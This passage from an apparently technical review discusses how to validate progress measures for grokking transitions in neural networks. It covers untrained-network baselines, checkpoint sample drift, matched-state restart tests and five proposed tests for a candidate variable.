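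Signals that do not require such knowledge have been less reliable. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) shows a spectral signal rising in a run that never generalised. A fixed alarm rule based on that signal never triggered on a set of 16 runs, five of which grokked.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Random numbers are too easy a baseline for the agreement score, because averaging activations over answers already creates some structure in a network that has learned nothing. Sivasankar measured this with 200 untrained networks per task:

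| Task | 95th percentile, Gaussian noise | 95th percentile, untrained networks | Highest untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of five objects (S5) | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Symmetries of a 16-sided polygon (D16) | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

On S5, a score of 0.30 would look highly significant next to noise but is unremarkable for an untrained network.

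The first version's significance test had a more basic flaw. It shuffled the units' strongest frequencies among the units and recomputed the score, but the score depends only on how many units share each frequency, which shuffling does not change. Every shuffle therefore gave the same score as the real data, apart from rounding error. Sivasankar replaced the test with the comparison to untrained networks.

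*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such baselines throughout the field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Similarly, the paper reports that a simple classifier using a language model with random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive. It also suggests other baselines, such as resetting only one block of a network or using a partly trained checkpoint.

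An untrained network provides a measure's baseline value, but comparing against it cannot rule out changes that any training would cause. Ruling those out requires a network that trains without acquiring the mechanism, as in Howe's blocked runs or Nanda and colleagues' runs without weight decay, where the networks only memorised.

An untrained network can also be too weak a baseline for a probe, a classifier that reads a network's internal state. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) studied a recurrent-depth model, which applies the same layers repeatedly before answering. The questions required following a chain of relations and had 40 possible answers. When the questions were written as sentences, a probe identified the correct answer to 5.6% of those the model could not yet answer. The same probe scored 2.5% on an untrained copy, which is chance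 level. But a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer scored 4.8%, so most of the apparent gain could have come from some answers being more common. The result was more convincing when symbols replaced the sentences, with the probe scoring 10.2% and both baselines 4.6%.

### When progress changes the sample

The next step would have been to repeat the probe at successive checkpoints to see whether the answer became easier to read. Lam-Muir found that the checkpoints could not be compared properly, because the probe used only questions that the model had not yet answered correctly. As the model learned, questions left the sample, so any change in the probe's accuracy could have come from the change in questions.

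For example, suppose a probe succeeds on 20% of type A questions and 5% of type B questions, and these rates never change. If the network learns type B sooner, type A might grow from a quarter of the remaining questions to three quarters. The probe's accuracy would then rise from 8.75% to 16.25%, even though the network's internal representation of each question had not changed. If the network learned type A sooner, accuracy would fall, which could hide a real improvement.

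A fixed set of questions would avoid the problem, but Lam-Muir could not find a large enough one. From one checkpoint to the next, only 54.6% of the eligible questions remained eligible. The plan required at least two questions for each of the 40 answers, and no two neighbouring checkpoints shared enough eligible questions to meet this requirement. No question was eligible throughout the stage. Lam-Muir rejected five workarounds, including smoothing the curve and lowering the requirement, because none would have answered the original research question.

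Most of the progress measures in earlier sections avoid this difficulty by using the same inputs at every checkpoint, as Carroll and colleagues did with their 512 sequences. Reselecting the strongest attention heads at each checkpoint brings back a milder form of the difficulty, because the highest of many noisy scores will be fairly high even if no head has changed.

### Do equal values mean equal futures?

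If a progress variable is sufficient, checkpoints with the same value should respond the same way to further training. No variable computed only from a network's outputs can guarantee this, because networks that behave identically now can still train differently later. Qinyou Wang (2026) formally describes such networks in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*. One known cause of the difference is rescaling a network's weights in a way that leaves its function unchanged.

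Consider a hidden unit that multiplies a positive input x by u and has an output weight v, so that it contributes uvx. The pairs u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same output. Under gradient descent with very small steps, however, the product uv changes at a rate proportional to

$$u^2 + v^2,$$

which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The second network therefore initially learns about 50 times as fast. Ordinary training may never produce such an extreme pair, so whether real checkpoints differ in this way is an empirical question.

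In *Training, learning and inference*, Mian Wang (2026) matched checkpoints from 13 runs of nanoGPT, a small language-model program, by loss, accuracy, step count and other quantities, and reports finding pairs that later developed different abilities. The design does not support a general conclusion, because Wang does not state how close the matches were or how many pairs were compared, and kept only the pairs that diverged. Wang also did not restart the same checkpoint several times as a baseline, so random variation in training could explain the differences.

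That baseline matters because even almost identical states can diverge, as Liu and colleagues' slightly perturbed checkpoints did. As with a committor, the test should measure whether and when the networks acquire the same mechanism, rather than whether they give identical answers.

A sound matched-state test collects checkpoints with nearly equal values of the variable from different runs and restarts each one several times. The useful quantity is

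$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where the first variance is between checkpoints and the second is between restarts of the same checkpoint. For a sufficient variable, ρ should be close to 0, because knowing which checkpoint a branch came from would add nothing. This extends the chemists' histogram test to outcomes such as finishing times.

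Truong's experiment with pulses of weight decay comes closest to this design. Truong sorted the checkpoints into a three-by-three grid by weight norm and training loss, then removed the average differences between cells. After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the remaining variance in the pulse's effect, which gives a ρ of 0.93. This suggests that weight norm and training loss together are not sufficient to predict the effect. Within a cell, the pulse's effect on test loss typically differed by a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints, compared with 1.25 between restarts.

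The cells were coarse, though, and a single cell could span a hundredfold range of loss, so some of the variation between checkpoints may come from imperfect matching. The experiment measured the response to a pulse on a single task, not the time to generalisation.

A progress variable may also need to include its rate of change. In 14 of Kataria's runs, the weight norm at memorisation was almost uncorrelated with grokking time (correlation 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. These runs had different training settings, which could have affected both how fast the norm fell and when the network grokked.

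### Five tests for a proposed variable

Before starting, researchers should fix the formula, the inputs and the definition of the transition. They can then test each of the five demands:

1. *Lead.* Use the variable to forecast the transition in new runs, and report the warning time, the error and the false-alarm rate together. The forecast should beat both the average transition time and a forecast based on memorisation. Sivasankar's score led grokking in many runs but barely predicted its timing.
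2. *Specificity.* Compute the variable on untrained networks, on random walks with matching step sizes and on networks trained so that the mechanism cannot form. In some of these networks, part of the mechanism should be useful for another purpose, since that is where Howe's first signal failed. If the variable depends on a basis, try a wrong one with equal-rise thresholds, which removed the apparent advantage on D16.
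3. *Sufficiency.* Match checkpoints closely on the variable, restart each one several times with its full optimiser state, and calculate ρ. Truong's value of 0.93 for coarse matches on weight norm and loss shows how far a pair of ordinary measurements can fall short.
4. *Causal connection.* Change the structure that the variable measures while keeping weight decay and the other settings the same, then see whether the transition moves. The withdrawn claim about synchronisation rested on an experiment that did the reverse.
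5. *Transfer.* Apply the same formula and threshold to new seeds, learning rates and tasks. Use many seeds, because the seed and even rounding can decide whether a small network generalises. Howe's fixed delay worked for a wider model and a new language but not for a different learning rate.
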